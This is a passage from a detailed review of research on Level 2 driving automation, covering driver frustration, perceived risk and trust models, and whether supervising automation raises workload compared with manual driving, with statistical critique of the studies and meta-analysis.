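A single bad experience can affect many later drives. One user stopped using the system for about a month after the car braked from 80 mph to about 40 mph on a clear interstate. Drivers who switch the automation off no longer have to supervise it, so studies of people driving with it on may miss those it frustrates most.

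Less frustration is not always a good sign, however. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) drew on the same 103 interviews and found that drivers became complacent with Autopilot over time, and some let their minds wander or even slept. FSD Beta, by contrast, needed constant supervision. A system that keeps making mistakes is annoying to use, but it gives the driver more reason to stay alert.

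These users are not typical drivers. Nordhoff recruited them through Tesla forums and social media, 91% were men, and 30% were engineers. Enthusiasts may tolerate more than other people, but they also deliberately test new software, so they find more of its faults. Many of the complaints about FSD Beta concern turns and junctions, which drivers who use a Level 2 system only on motorways rarely encounter.

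### Annoying warnings and annoying control

Recent surveys show widespread irritation with driver assistance, but most of it concerns warnings and emergency functions. These act while a person is driving, and many are on by default. Drivers have to turn Level 2 control on, so those who leave it off do not necessarily dislike it.

In the UK, the consumer organization Which? surveyed 1,584 car owners in January 2025. Passingham, in *Is technology ruining new cars?*, reports that more than half of drivers with assistance functions turned off at least one of them at least some of the time. The figure was 46% for speed limit assistance, 42% for lane keeping assistance (corrective steering, not lane centring) and 34% for automatic emergency braking.

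False alarms and intrusive sounds cause much of the frustration. AUTO BILD's *Assistenzsysteme im Auto* reports a German survey in which only 35% of drivers were "very satisfied" with their assistance systems, and links low acceptance to false alarms. Autobody News' *More Drivers Embracing ADAS Features Like Lane Departure Prevention, Speed Alerts* describes a check of settings in American cars, which found visual speed alerts switched on in 70% of vehicles but audible ones in only 14%. JD Power, an American market research company, surveyed 78,514 buyers and lessees of 2026 cars and found significant improvements in assistance alerts, but among owners who described a problem with distraction, 18% named these alerts as the source.

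There is less evidence on the control functions themselves. Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* covers a summer 2026 survey of 1,350 UK motorists, commissioned by a car dealership group. Of those whose cars had ACC, 25.9% never used it, and another 7% said they would not know how to. Some non-users may find it annoying, but others may drive mostly in town or see no need for it.

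In JD Power's 2026 study of car technology, driver-assistance systems that require hands on the wheel did better than the more advanced hands-free ones, according to Auto Remarketing's *JD Power 2026 U.S. Tech Experience Index*. Carscoops reports that owners rated the hands-free systems lower for overall experience even though they had slightly fewer problems to report with them.

AAA's road test makes the greater frustration with hands-free cars more puzzling, because drivers had to intervene every 24 minutes in those cars, compared with every 8 minutes in hands-on ones. One possible explanation is that people expect more from a system that lets them take their hands off the wheel, so each request to put them back feels like a failure. These requests came about every 15 minutes, more often than the interventions.

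## Perceived risk when the automation drives in real traffic

Some of the moments that annoy drivers also frighten them, as when the Mercedes accelerated towards a lorry while the driver was waiting to overtake it. A frightened driver has good reason to watch the road more closely and stay ready to take over, which could make the automation harder to supervise. Researchers know a fair amount about what frightens drivers, but they have hardly tested whether the fear adds to workload.

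### Felt danger, actual danger and trust

Perceived risk is the danger a driver feels at a given moment. *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation* (He, Stapel and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes it from actual risk, which combines the probability of an accident with its severity. A driver who follows 22 m behind another car at 100 km/h is only 0.8 seconds behind it and could hit it if it braked hard, but may feel safe after years of driving this way. Drivers may also feel in danger when their car brakes late, even if it has enough room to stop.

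Trust is an attitude to the system. He and colleagues adopt a definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something important. A driver can trust ACC in general and still be scared when a van cuts in.

People who feel more at risk usually trust the automation less, but not always. *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, a survey of Level 2 users, found that more neurotic people felt less safe but did not trust the system less. People who drove more had more trust in the system but did not feel significantly safer.

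Researchers disagree about whether perceived risk shapes trust, trust shapes perceived risk, or each affects the other. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), people given information that presented automated cars as low-risk trusted them more than a control group did. Beliefs about risk can therefore change trust, although trust may also change beliefs about risk.

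### What makes a supervised drive feel dangerous

Merging vehicles are unsettling partly because the driver can see them coming before the car reacts. In He and colleagues' simulator, the automation responded to a merging vehicle only when the vehicle's centre crossed the lane line, a delay they considered typical of current systems. If a vehicle moves sideways at 1 m/s from the middle of a lane 3.5 m wide, its centre takes 1.75 seconds to reach the line. At 100 km/h, the car behind travels 49 m in that time, and its driver cannot tell from the car's movement whether it has detected the merging vehicle.

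Late braking causes the same doubt. Until the car starts to slow down, a driver cannot feel whether it will brake late or not at all. The doubt is reasonable, because a Level 2 system can miss a hazard without warning the driver. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes an experiment with such a failure, in which a simulated Level 2 car headed for a side collision with a motorcycle and only the driver could prevent it.

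Lane position determines how much room there is for error. A car 1.8 m wide in a lane 2.6 m wide has 40 cm to spare on each side, so a small steering error that would go unnoticed on a motorway can be alarming. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (He, Happee and Wang, 2023) includes this in a model where perceived risk depends on how difficult a collision would be to avoid. Imprecise steering by the driver's own car and uncertainty about what other vehicles will do both increase perceived risk.

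A single rating may not show how long perceived risk lasts. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, showed 2,164 people video clips of merging and braking on a motorway. They estimated that perceived risk typically rose around the manoeuvre and fell more gradually afterwards. But their method assumed a quick rise and a slower fall, based on simulator ratings, so the data only partly support this pattern. The participants were also watching videos rather than supervising a car.

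### Predicting perceived risk from gaps and braking

The 2022 simulator study by He and colleagues had 25 participants. The simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h with ACC and lane centring, and participants could use the pedals but not steer. In nine types of event, a vehicle merged 5, 15 or 25 m ahead and then braked at 2, 5 or 8 m/s². In a tenth type, the vehicle ahead braked hard without a merge. Participants experienced each type twice. After every event, they rated how dangerous it had been and how much they trusted the automation.

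The equation for perceived risk, on a scale from 0 to 10, is:

Perceived risk = 9.384 − 2.473 × ln(gap) − 0.038 × years licensed − 0.201 × braking + 0.470 × gender

The gap is the smallest distance to the vehicle ahead in metres, and ln is the natural logarithm. Braking is the other vehicle's acceleration in m/s², so it is a negative number. Gender is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. For a man who has had a licence for 19 years, when the gap shrinks to 5 m and the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the prediction is:

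9.384 − (2.473 × 1.609) − (0.038 × 19) − (0.201 × −8) = 6.3

If the gap never falls below 25 m and the other vehicle brakes at only 2 m/s², the prediction for the same man is 1.1. Because the prediction depends on the logarithm of the gap, halving the gap adds 1.7 points whether it shrinks from 30 m to 15 m or from 10 m to 5 m. Increasing the braking from 2 to 8 m/s² adds 1.2 points.

The equation for trust is similar:

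Trust = 8.780 − 6.265 / TTC + 0.125 × braking + 0.016 × years licensed + 0.372 × repetition

TTC is the shortest time to collision, the number of seconds until the vehicles would touch if both kept their current speeds. If it falls from 10 seconds to 2, predicted trust falls by 2.5 points. Participants trusted the automation slightly more the second time they experienced an event, but repetition had no significant effect on perceived risk. This is further evidence that trust and perceived risk are separate, even though their average ratings for the different events were strongly correlated (r = −0.92).

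The risk equation explains 94% of the variation in the events' average ratings but only 49% in individual ratings, with a typical error of 1.8 points. It therefore predicts which events people find frightening much better than how frightened a particular driver will be. The gender effect is based on only six women and could plausibly be from 0.07 to 0.87 points.

He and colleagues excluded three participants from the equations because their gap to the vehicle ahead had fallen almost to zero, so some of the most frightening experiences are missing. The simulator did not move, nobody could get hurt, and the events came about a minute apart. The equation is valid only for gaps below 33 m and braking between 2 and 8 m/s², and its scores may not carry over to real roads.

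### Thirty drivers in a Toyota Corolla

Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022), in *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, studied 30 drivers in a 2020 Toyota Corolla, 18 of whom had used ACC before. They drove manually and with the automation along an 83 km route near Delft and Rotterdam. The route included a quiet highway, a busy one and a winding road with lanes 2.6 m wide. Drivers squeezed a sensor on their thumb when they felt at risk, and an experimenter asked them to rate their trust every 40 seconds.

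The drivers stayed involved in driving even with the automation on. They overrode lane centring 3.1 times a minute, and with ACC on, they kept their feet on or above the pedals 65.8% of the time. Both figures suggest that they were ready to intervene, but neither measures fear directly.

Stapel and colleagues counted an overruling whenever the driver's steering differed from the lane centring system's intended steering. The Corolla's lane centring cannot keep the car in its lane without the driver's help, so frequent overruling is expected. Drivers reported risk in only 2.9% of overrulings.

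Drivers kept their feet on or above the pedals most on the quiet highway (76.6% of the time) and least in congestion (50.5%), which would be surprising if hovering reflected fear. The quiet highway always came before the busy one, so drivers may have moved to a more comfortable position later. Drivers with high trust tended to keep their feet away from the pedals more, but an individual driver's foot position did not change with their trust.

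On questionnaires, drivers' average agreement with a set of statements was 65.4% for trust in the automation and 36.0% for perceived risk. The ratings did not change significantly over the drive, and earlier experience with automation made no significant difference. When drivers gave their ratings aloud on the road, trust in the automation was higher, at 75.4%, and trust in the situation as a whole was 83.7%. Stapel and colleagues think the gap between these two spoken ratings reflects drivers' confidence in themselves.

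Perceived risk did not differ significantly between automated and manual driving, although trust in the situation was 2 percentage points lower with the automation on. On the quiet highway, the automation reduced the number of times the car was less than 0.8 seconds behind another vehicle from 80.6 to 11.4 an hour, but drivers had seldom noticed the danger of following so closely.

Drivers who had more conflicts over steering, or who braked or accelerated more often against ACC, did not report significantly less trust in the automation afterwards. Stapel and colleagues suggest that the conflicts may have been too small to matter, or so frequent that a few more made no difference. But this analysis had only about two dozen drivers, so a correlation weaker than about 0.4 would not have been significant. It also compared drivers with each other, so it cannot rule out that a driver's trust drops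 after a conflict and soon recovers.

The researchers also recorded heart rate, pupil size and skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes people sweat slightly. The table shows how these changed around various events, and how often drivers reported risk.

| Event | Drivers reported risk | Skin conductance | Heart rate | Pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong braking | 6.5% | Rose | Rose | Widened |
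| Less than 3 seconds to collision | 5.3% | Rose most | No change | No change |
| Less than 0.8 seconds behind another vehicle | 3.2% | No change | No change | No change |
| Driver and lane centring disagreed | 2.9% | No change | No change | No change |
| Driver accelerated with ACC on | 0.6% | No change | No change | Widened briefly beforehand |

Skin conductance was the most useful measure. During strong braking, it peaked 1.25 seconds before deceleration did, which suggests a response to the danger rather than to the effort of braking. But it stood out from normal variation in fewer than half of the risky events. A neural network that used all three signals could not reliably distinguish risky moments from uneventful ones.

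Averages over longer stretches of road were even harder to interpret. Skin conductance suggested slightly more arousal with the automation on. One measure of heart rate variability also suggested more arousal in the results, but Stapel and colleagues write in their discussion that it suggested less.

Drivers also had trouble reporting risk with the squeeze sensor. Half sometimes forgot to squeeze it, half sometimes squeezed it late, and only eight had no difficulty with it. That the study found no difference in perceived risk between automated and manual driving is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Toyota's European company funded the work and employed one of the authors, which is a reason for some caution about the conclusion that drivers had an appropriate attitude to safety.

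### Does perceived risk add to workload?

Perceived risk could increase workload by keeping drivers ready to intervene. Holding a foot over a pedal takes some physical effort, and a driver who expects to brake has to keep judging when to do it. But Stapel and colleagues did not measure workload in the Corolla, so their results do not show whether the drivers who held a foot over a pedal most had the highest workload.

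Fear could also make drivers watch the road more closely. *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) found that when the automation made an error, people in a high-risk condition reported being more aware of the situation than those in a low-risk condition. AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* interprets poorer detection-response results at Level 2 as a sign that drivers were paying more attention to the road. The first result connects risk with attention and the second connects attention with workload, but they come from different people in different cars.

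Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, measured both quantities in the same drivers. Sixteen people used a simulated Level 3 car and rated their trust, their workload and the risk of an accident whenever the simulation paused at certain intersections. Some stretches of road had construction zones. The model calculates each driver's next level of risk and workload from the current one:

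Next risk = a₁ × risk + b₁ × construction + c₁

Next workload = a₂ × workload + b₂ × construction + c₂

Construction is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. On average, b₁ and b₂ were both positive, so perceived risk and workload both rose in the zones. If perceived risk added to workload, the second equation would also need a term for current perceived risk. Jeevanandam and Jain left this term out, citing earlier work that found a weak link between trust and workload. That work does not establish whether perceived risk affects workload.

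*A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026), their follow-up with 20 people, makes the same assumption. The two ratings could therefore have risen together because a construction zone is more frightening and more complicated to drive through, and complicated traffic can raise workload by itself.

Other studies combine trust and workload in a single question. *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs* (2025) presents a questionnaire that asks people whether their mental load decreased as they came to trust the car's sensors. A driver who agrees reports that the two are linked, but the answer does not measure either one separately.

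Bodily signals are similarly ambiguous. In *How do drivers perceive risks during automated driving scenarios*, Perello March et al. (2023) found that blood oxygenation in the brain rose along with reported risk as traffic became more complex, even among people with high trust, and took this as a sign of perceived risk. Vasta and Biondi describe a 2022 study in which Radhakrishnan and others interpreted lower bodily activation during partially automated driving as lower workload. If the same kind of signal can indicate either perceived risk or workload, it cannot show that one causes the other.

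*When Context Dominates* (2026) provides evidence against a simple link between perceived risk and workload. The type of hazard strongly affected how well drivers took over, but it had no significant effect on their workload ratings, which were generally low. The link could also run the other way, with difficulty making a task feel risky. He, Happee and Wang assume this in their 2023 model, following the psychologist Ray Fuller.

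Frightened drivers may also stop supervising the automation and take control themselves. In the 2022 simulator study, seven of the 25 participants braked at least once, and they reported more risk and less trust than the others. On a real road, braking would usually have switched ACC off, so measurements made with the automation on may miss frightened drivers as well as frustrated ones.

Perceived risk can explain why supervising is harder than driving manually only if drivers also feel more at risk with the automation on. Drivers in the Corolla did not feel more at risk, as far as the thumb sensor could detect. Fear may well add to workload during a late merge or a sudden swerve, but there is little evidence that it raises workload over a whole trip.

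### When drivers feel too little risk

Feeling safe can be dangerous, because a driver who feels no risk has less reason to supervise the car. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021) found that the drivers they surveyed felt safe most of the time (an average of 4.22 on a scale from 1 to 5). The drivers said they also monitored the car most of the time (4.34), but more of them texted, ate or looked at the landscape with the automation on than when driving manually. In the survey that separated neuroticism from trust, people who trusted the automation more also did more of these activities.

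The Corolla drivers were more cautious. They said they would monitor the road as much as in manual driving or slightly more, and would not do more distracting tasks. But they were fairly willing to use the automation when tired, which is when supervising is hardest. The Corolla's weak steering may have kept them aware that they were needed.

Stapel (2021), in *On-road Assessment of Driver Workload and Awareness in Automated Vehicles*, reports that drivers on highways turned their heads less with the automation on than when driving manually, but that these movements tended to increase over the first six weeks of use. It is unclear whether the increase meant that drivers were becoming less attentive or scanning the traffic better.

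Stapel argues that drivers who underestimate the work of monitoring may not supervise attentively of their own accord. Stapel recommends giving drivers a more accurate sense of how much work supervision takes and what the system cannot do, rather than making the task harder or more frightening.

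## Whether workload is higher with the automation on

Researchers who compared Level 2 driving with manual driving have variously found higher workload, lower workload or no difference. Part of the disagreement comes from the measures, because drivers' own ratings and their response times often indicate opposite changes in workload. But studies that used the same questionnaire also disagree, so differences in drivers and set-ups must also contribute.

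### Studies that found an increase

In *Partially automated driving has higher workload than manual driving*, Kim, Revell and colleagues (2023) had eight people drive three Level 2 cars on highways and in towns. The drivers rated their workload higher with the automation on than when driving manually. They also rated it higher in towns than on highways, and less experienced drivers gave higher ratings than more experienced ones.

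Eight drivers is a very small sample. If all eight rated automated driving as harder, a sign test, which only counts how many did, would give a p-value of 0.008. If one driver disagreed, the p-value would rise to 0.07, which is not significant. Testing each person in several cars produces more ratings but doesn't increase the number of drivers. Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) add in *From Driver to Supervisor* that all eight belonged to the project team, so they may have had a good idea of what the study was testing. Jaguar Land Rover part-funded the work and had staff among the authors.

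A 2020 conference paper by Kim and colleagues also reports higher workload with the automation on. Its study too had eight drivers and came from the same programme, so the paper probably describes the same drives and should not count as a second finding.

According to Figalová and colleagues, Kim's team suggested several reasons for the difference in ratings: monitoring the car took mental effort, drivers had to build a new mental model to follow what the automation was doing, they were often frustrated, and real traffic made them feel at risk. These interpretations are plausible, but the study did not vary any of these factors separately.

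In 2016, Banks and Stanton reported a larger study with the same result. Their 32 drivers rated workload at 42% with the automation on and 27% when driving manually. Ratings for mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration were all higher with the automation on. Stapel and colleagues list several features of the study that could have raised the workload rating for automated driving. The car was a prototype, the drivers had no training with it and reported problems with its behaviour, and they had to perform three sideways manoeuvres and answer interview questions during the trip. They also had only about 9 minutes with the automation on, and Banks and Stanton thought the high ratings might simply reflect first-time use.

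Both results surprised people because earlier research had found lower workload with automation. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) combined 32 studies in which people rated their workload. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 43.5 for manual driving, 38.6 with ACC and 22.7 when the car both steered and controlled its speed. Stanton co-wrote that review and worked on both later studies, so a research group's prior opinion is unlikely to explain the difference in results.

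However, the review's last category included cars whose drivers did not have to watch the road. Stapel and colleagues picked out the six automated conditions that would count as Level 2 and found a smaller reduction, of 13.5 points. Most of the studies also used simulators, where drivers can stop monitoring without anyone getting hurt.

### Tesla owners and newcomers

The Dutch motorway study by Stapel and colleagues is the clearest example of conflicting results within one experiment. In March 2017, eight Tesla owners and eight people with no experience of driving automation drove a rented Model S 75D on the busy Amsterdam ring road, which has many junctions, and on a quiet, straight motorway between Almere and Lelystad. They rated their workload on the raw TLX after each condition and, while driving, responded to a recurring sound in a detection response task (DRT). Because some data were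 missing, the ratings cover 15 people and the response times 14.

| Drivers and road | Rating, manual | Rating, automated | Response, manual | Response, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners, busy | 48.3 | 24.3 | 491 ms | 548 ms |
| Owners, quiet | 32.0 | 10.2 | 386 ms | 379 ms |
| Newcomers, busy | 42.6 | 42.9 | 460 ms | 532 ms |
| Newcomers, quiet | 29.6 | 24.7 | 420 ms | 451 ms |

Owners rated their workload 22.9 points lower with the automation on (p = 0.003). Newcomers rated it only 2.3 points lower, which could easily be chance. But across all drivers and both roads, responses were 38 ms slower with the automation on (p = 0.006). The slowing averaged 64 ms on the busy road and 13 ms on the quiet one, though the difference between the roads was not quite significant (p = 0.065). Neither the automation nor the road showed an effect on heart rate.

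A 38 ms delay is short enough that a car at 30 m/s travels only about 1.1 m, so it matters only as a sign of how busy the driver is. Traffic and conversation had larger effects in the same study. Responses were 99 ms slower on the busy road than on the quiet one, and 240 ms slower while the driver was talking.

Stapel and colleagues first considered whether drivers responded more slowly because they were underloaded and had stopped paying attention. They rejected this explanation because drivers did not rate themselves as sleepier with the automation on, each automated stretch lasted only about 10 minutes, and responses did not get slower as the drive went on. The slowing was also greatest on the busy road, where a driver is least likely to be bored. This last reason is the strongest, because underload should have produced the opposite pattern.

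They concluded that owners underestimated the work of monitoring. Automation may make driving more demanding even though owners feel less effort, or it may reduce the demands by less than owners think, so careful monitoring uses capacity they believe is spare. In either case, owners may think they can spare attention for a phone call or a look at the touchscreen when they cannot.

Stapel and colleagues recruited the owners through a Tesla forum and note that people who like their car may express this by rating it as easy to use, which could also explain the owners' ratings. One of the eight owners was the study's safety instructor, who had watched eight other participants before taking part. Liking the car is less likely to affect response times on the DRT. But the researchers told drivers to stay attentive and sat in the car with them, so the DRT results reflect careful supervision, and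 an owner commuting alone may supervise less carefully.

### Studies that found low workload or no difference

Stapel and colleagues also describe a test by Heikoop and others, later published in 2019, in which professional drivers followed another car on a highway in a Tesla Model S. The drivers had never used automated steering but received 30 minutes of training on a test track. They rated their workload at only 19% on average, and their ratings fell during the trip. This suggests that supervising can feel easy even to a newcomer. But following one car is a simple task, and the test included no manual drive for comparison, so it cannot show that the automation reduced workload.

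Figalová and colleagues compared manual driving with Level 2 and Level 3 automation, using 30 drivers who had never used driving automation. Each drove a modified Volkswagen Golf for about 17 minutes in each mode on a test track near Stuttgart, at 50 km/h on the straights and 20 km/h in the bends, with no other traffic. The automation drove identically at both levels, except that in Level 2 the safety driver once made the car drift to the right. Participants had to notice and correct the drift, and six did not. The car-parts maker Bosch supplied the car and the track and employed one of the authors.

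Total TLX workload scores did not differ significantly between manual and Level 2 driving (p = 0.50), but were lower in Level 3. The car drove the same way at both automated levels, so supervising it in Level 2, together with the single drift, seems to have offset the workload saved by not having to steer.

The researchers also played sounds such as laughter and helicopter noise through headphones and measured drivers' brain responses with EEG. The response averaged 1.44 microvolts in manual driving, 1.05 in Level 2 and 0.92 in Level 3. A smaller response usually means that driving leaves less capacity for other things. That would make Level 3 the most demanding, although drivers rated it the easiest and were allowed to relax. Figalová and colleagues therefore suggest that drivers may have paid less attention to outside sounds because the sounds mattered less to them when they were not steering.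 The result shows a change in attention but is poor evidence of a change in workload.

Several other road studies found no clear difference in ratings. Vasta and Biondi list a 2018 study by Solís-Marcos and others in which 23 people drove a Volvo S90. Some were owners, with an average of 4.5 months' experience. Both owners and newcomers had similar TLX totals with the automation on and off. Stapel and colleagues add that these drivers made more mistakes on a visual side task with the automation on, even though they looked at the task for longer.

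The 21 drivers in Wilson and colleagues' highway study also gave similar total workload ratings in both modes, although some had at times believed the automation was on when it was off. Mode confusion may therefore not show up in workload ratings, since a driver who is wrongly sure of the mode doesn't notice a problem.

In a 2016 study by Naujoks and others, 32 drivers used a Mercedes E-Class in congested traffic and reported less mental effort with the automation on.

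### The Utah studies

Researchers at the University of Utah have tested more drivers on real roads than most research groups have. In their pilot study, *Driver arousal and workload under partial vehicle automation* (2020), 28 people drove a Cadillac CT6, a Tesla Model S and a Volvo XC90 over a 44-mile stretch of road. The researchers found no difference between manual and Level 2 driving on any of five measures: heart rate, heart rate variability, one EEG rhythm, and the speed and accuracy of responses to a side task.

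The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Unlike an ordinary significance test, it can support the hypothesis of no difference, and here it did so strongly. But the result depends on how large a difference the other hypothesis predicts. If it predicts a large one, data from a small real difference may appear to support no difference.

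The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* (2020) describes a Utah study that compared two age groups on different types of road. Vasta and Biondi's list contains three papers that probably came from this study, since each had 71 drivers, 25 of them women. None found an overall difference in heart activity, EEG or response times between driving with the automation on and off, though one found that responses slowed more during the drive with it on. Counting the papers as three separate studies would overstate the evidence for no difference.

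The university's 2023 report for the AAA Foundation tested whether practice matters. Its 30 drivers had never used Level 2 automation. After about 90 minutes of training, they drove both manually and with the automation on, using two interstate highways near Salt Lake City, I-15, which is straight and busy, and I-80, which winds through mountains. They then took the car home for six to eight weeks of commuting and repeated the test. The five models, from 2017 and 2018, were two Teslas, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan.

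Drivers responded to a vibration on the forearm by pressing a button. The table shows how much slower they were with the automation on:

| Road | Before the weeks of practice | After |
|---|---|---|
| I-15, straight | 45 ms | 20 ms |
| I-80, mountain | 48 ms | 45 ms |

Drivers responded 96 ms more slowly while driving than while sitting in the parked car. In most conditions, the automation slowed them further by slightly less than half that amount. Practice reduced this extra delay on the easier road but hardly at all on the mountain road. Drivers also missed slightly more signals with the automation on.

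The EEG results showed no such effect. The theta rhythm at the front of the head, which tends to get stronger with mental effort, was almost equally strong in both modes (p = 0.99). The alpha rhythm at the back of the head, which the researchers used to measure visual attention, did not differ significantly either (p = 0.63).

The EEG result is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. Theta clearly differed between driving and sitting in a parked car, but not between the mountain road and the straight one, even though response times differed between the two roads. Nor did it reliably differ between driving and a memory task done while parked. A measure that misses these differences could easily miss a small effect of automation.

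The response-time analysis also used more data, about 56,000 individual responses, while the EEG analysis had only one value per driver for each drive. However, the response-time model allowed drivers to have different average response times but assumed that the automation slowed them all by the same amount. Drivers probably differ in how much it slows them, so the very small p-values exaggerate how certain the result is.

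During the weeks of commuting, the same 30 people reported that the automation made driving less stressful, and increasingly so over time, although their response times suggested more load and their brain rhythms suggested no change. On the commutes, drivers could choose when to use the automation, whereas in the tests they had to use it. They had it on for more than 70% of their commuting time but used it less when driving was demanding. Vasta and Biondi suggest that some of the workload in such studies may come from being made to use the automation.

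*This is your brain on autopilot 2.0* (McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues, 2024) reports the same test of the same 30 drivers, so it does not add a second result.

### The average across studies

Vasta and Biondi's meta-analysis is the most thorough attempt to combine the evidence. It covers 41 studies published between 2010 and May 2024, with 1,482 participants in total. Not all of those studies measured workload, because the meta-analysis also covers where drivers look and what else they do at the wheel. The workload analysis uses 47 results from 26 groups of drivers, half on roads and half in simulators.

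To combine questionnaires with heart rates and response times, Vasta and Biondi converted each result into a standardized mean change, the difference between the two conditions divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the table, positive numbers mean workload was higher in manual driving, and negative numbers mean it was higher with the automation on.

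| Measure | Average difference | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All measures | 0.039 | −0.076 to 0.154 | 0.50 |
| Drivers' own ratings | 0.226 | −0.038 to 0.489 | 0.09 |
| Bodily signals | −0.028 | −0.171 to 0.115 | 0.70 |
| Performance, mostly DRT response times | −0.132 | −0.242 to −0.022 | 0.02 |

The result varied significantly with the type of measure (p < 0.001), but not with the setting (road or simulator) or the drivers' age or sex.

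Vasta and Biondi conclude that workload is unlikely to differ between driving with the automation on and driving with it off. They give little weight to the DRT result because the effect is small and only two of the eight studies behind it, those by Stapel and colleagues and the Utah group, found a significant difference on their own.

But a small effect would produce exactly this pattern. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.132, a study that tests each driver in both modes needs about:

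Drivers needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.132² = 450

The largest on-road study of workload had 71 drivers. A study of 30 would detect the slight slowing in responses on the detection response task (DRT) with the automation on only about one time in nine. The DRT results varied between studies no more than chance would predict, which suggests that they are consistent with a slight slowing and that most of the studies were too small to confirm it. The slowing may not mean higher workload, since an inattentive driver also responds slowly.

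### Why a non-significant average does not prove equality

A p-value of 0.50 means that the data are compatible with no difference. They are also compatible with every other value in the confidence interval, so the interval is more informative. The interval for all measures together is narrow and lies entirely within 0.2 of zero. Researchers who had decided beforehand that a difference below 0.2 was too small to matter could reasonably call the average difference negligible.

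They could not say the same about drivers' own ratings. If the standard deviation is 20 points on the TLX, the average rating is 4.5 points lower with the automation on, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 points higher to 9.8 points lower. That range includes both no reduction in workload and a reduction that most drivers would notice.

The overall average of 0.039 also combines measures that disagree. Ratings tend to show more load in manual driving, while response times tend to show more load with the automation on, so they partly cancel out. The average has a clear meaning only if all the measures capture the same thing, which is doubtful.

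Even among the ratings, the studies differ far more than chance would explain. Statisticians describe this with a quantity called Q, which would be about 16 for these 17 results if they differed only by chance. It was 76.9. The share of the variation that is not due to chance is roughly:

(76.9 − 16) / 76.9 = 79%

The automation therefore seems to have made some groups feel more loaded and others less, and the average may describe neither.

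The published studies may also be unrepresentative. Vasta and Biondi found signs of publication bias, because smaller and less precise studies tended to report larger effects. They also had to leave out non-significant results from three studies that reported too little detail. They argue that the missing results would make a difference in workload even less likely. That is reasonable for the average, but more results near zero would not explain why the existing ones conflict.

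### Experience, traffic, car or measure?

The table sets out the road and test-track studies that compared the two kinds of driving. "Higher" means more workload with the automation on.

| Study | Drivers | Car and setting | Own ratings | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 8, some more experienced | Three Level 2 cars, highway and town | Higher | – |
| Banks and Stanton | 32 newcomers | Prototype, short trip | Higher (42% against 27%) | – |
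| Stapel and colleagues, owners | 8 | Tesla Model S, motorway | Lower by 22.9 points | Responses slower in traffic |
| Stapel and colleagues, newcomers | 8 | Same | No clear difference | Responses slower |
| Solís-Marcos and others | 23, owners and newcomers | Volvo S90, road | No difference | More mistakes on a side task |
| Wilson and colleagues | 21 | Level 2 car, highway | No difference | – |
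| Naujoks and others | 32, some used to ACC | Mercedes E-Class, congestion | Lower | – |
| Figalová and colleagues | 30 newcomers | Volkswagen Golf prototype, test track | No difference | Smaller brain response to sounds |
| Utah pilot | 28 | Cadillac, Tesla and Volvo, road | – | No difference |
| Utah, two age groups | 71 | Level 2 cars, road | – | No overall difference |
| Utah, 2023 | 30 newcomers, then practised | Five models from 2017–2018, interstates | Less stress when commuting | Responses slower, EEG unchanged |

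Experience explains some of the conflict. In the Dutch study, only the owners felt clear relief, and in Kim's study, the less experienced drivers gave higher workload ratings. But results conflict even among newcomers, whose workload increased in Banks and Stanton's study and did not differ on the test track, while those in simulators have often reported a decrease. The Volvo S90 owners also felt no more relief than the newcomers did.

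Comparing owners with newcomers can also mislead, because people who dislike supervising the automation are less likely to buy such a car or keep using the feature. The 2023 Utah study avoided this problem by testing the same people before and after practice. Its results suggest that practice reduces the extra load on easy roads. However, it had no comparison group that drove manually over the same weeks, and participants may simply have got better at responding to the signal.

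Traffic may affect how much the automation slows drivers' responses. Responses slowed most on the Amsterdam ring road and, after practice, on the mountain highway, probably because drivers in complex surroundings have to follow the traffic and also judge whether the car is handling it. Workload ratings did not follow the same pattern. The Tesla owners felt about as much relief on the busy road (24.0 points) as on the quiet one (21.8 points), and the Mercedes drivers reported less effort in congestion, perhaps because driving slowly in a queue is tedious by hand but easy to supervise. Kim and colleagues found higher ratings in towns, but that result combines both modes, so it does not show that the automation added more work there.

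None of the studies can show how much workload depends on the car. Banks and Stanton's prototype had problems that a production car might not have, which probably raised its workload ratings. The studies used different drivers and roads as well as different cars. The Utah researchers had five models but did not compare them, because only one person drove the Cadillac and no more than nine drove any other. The cars with known model years date from 2018 or earlier, so the results may not apply to newer systems that steer more smoothly or let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

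The choice of workload measure explains more of the disagreement than any of the other three factors. It is the only one that produced conflicting results from the same people on the same roads, and it made a clear difference in the meta-analysis. It accounts for most of the conflict between ratings and response times, but it cannot explain why Banks and Stanton's drivers and the Tesla owners gave opposite answers, because both groups filled in the TLX.

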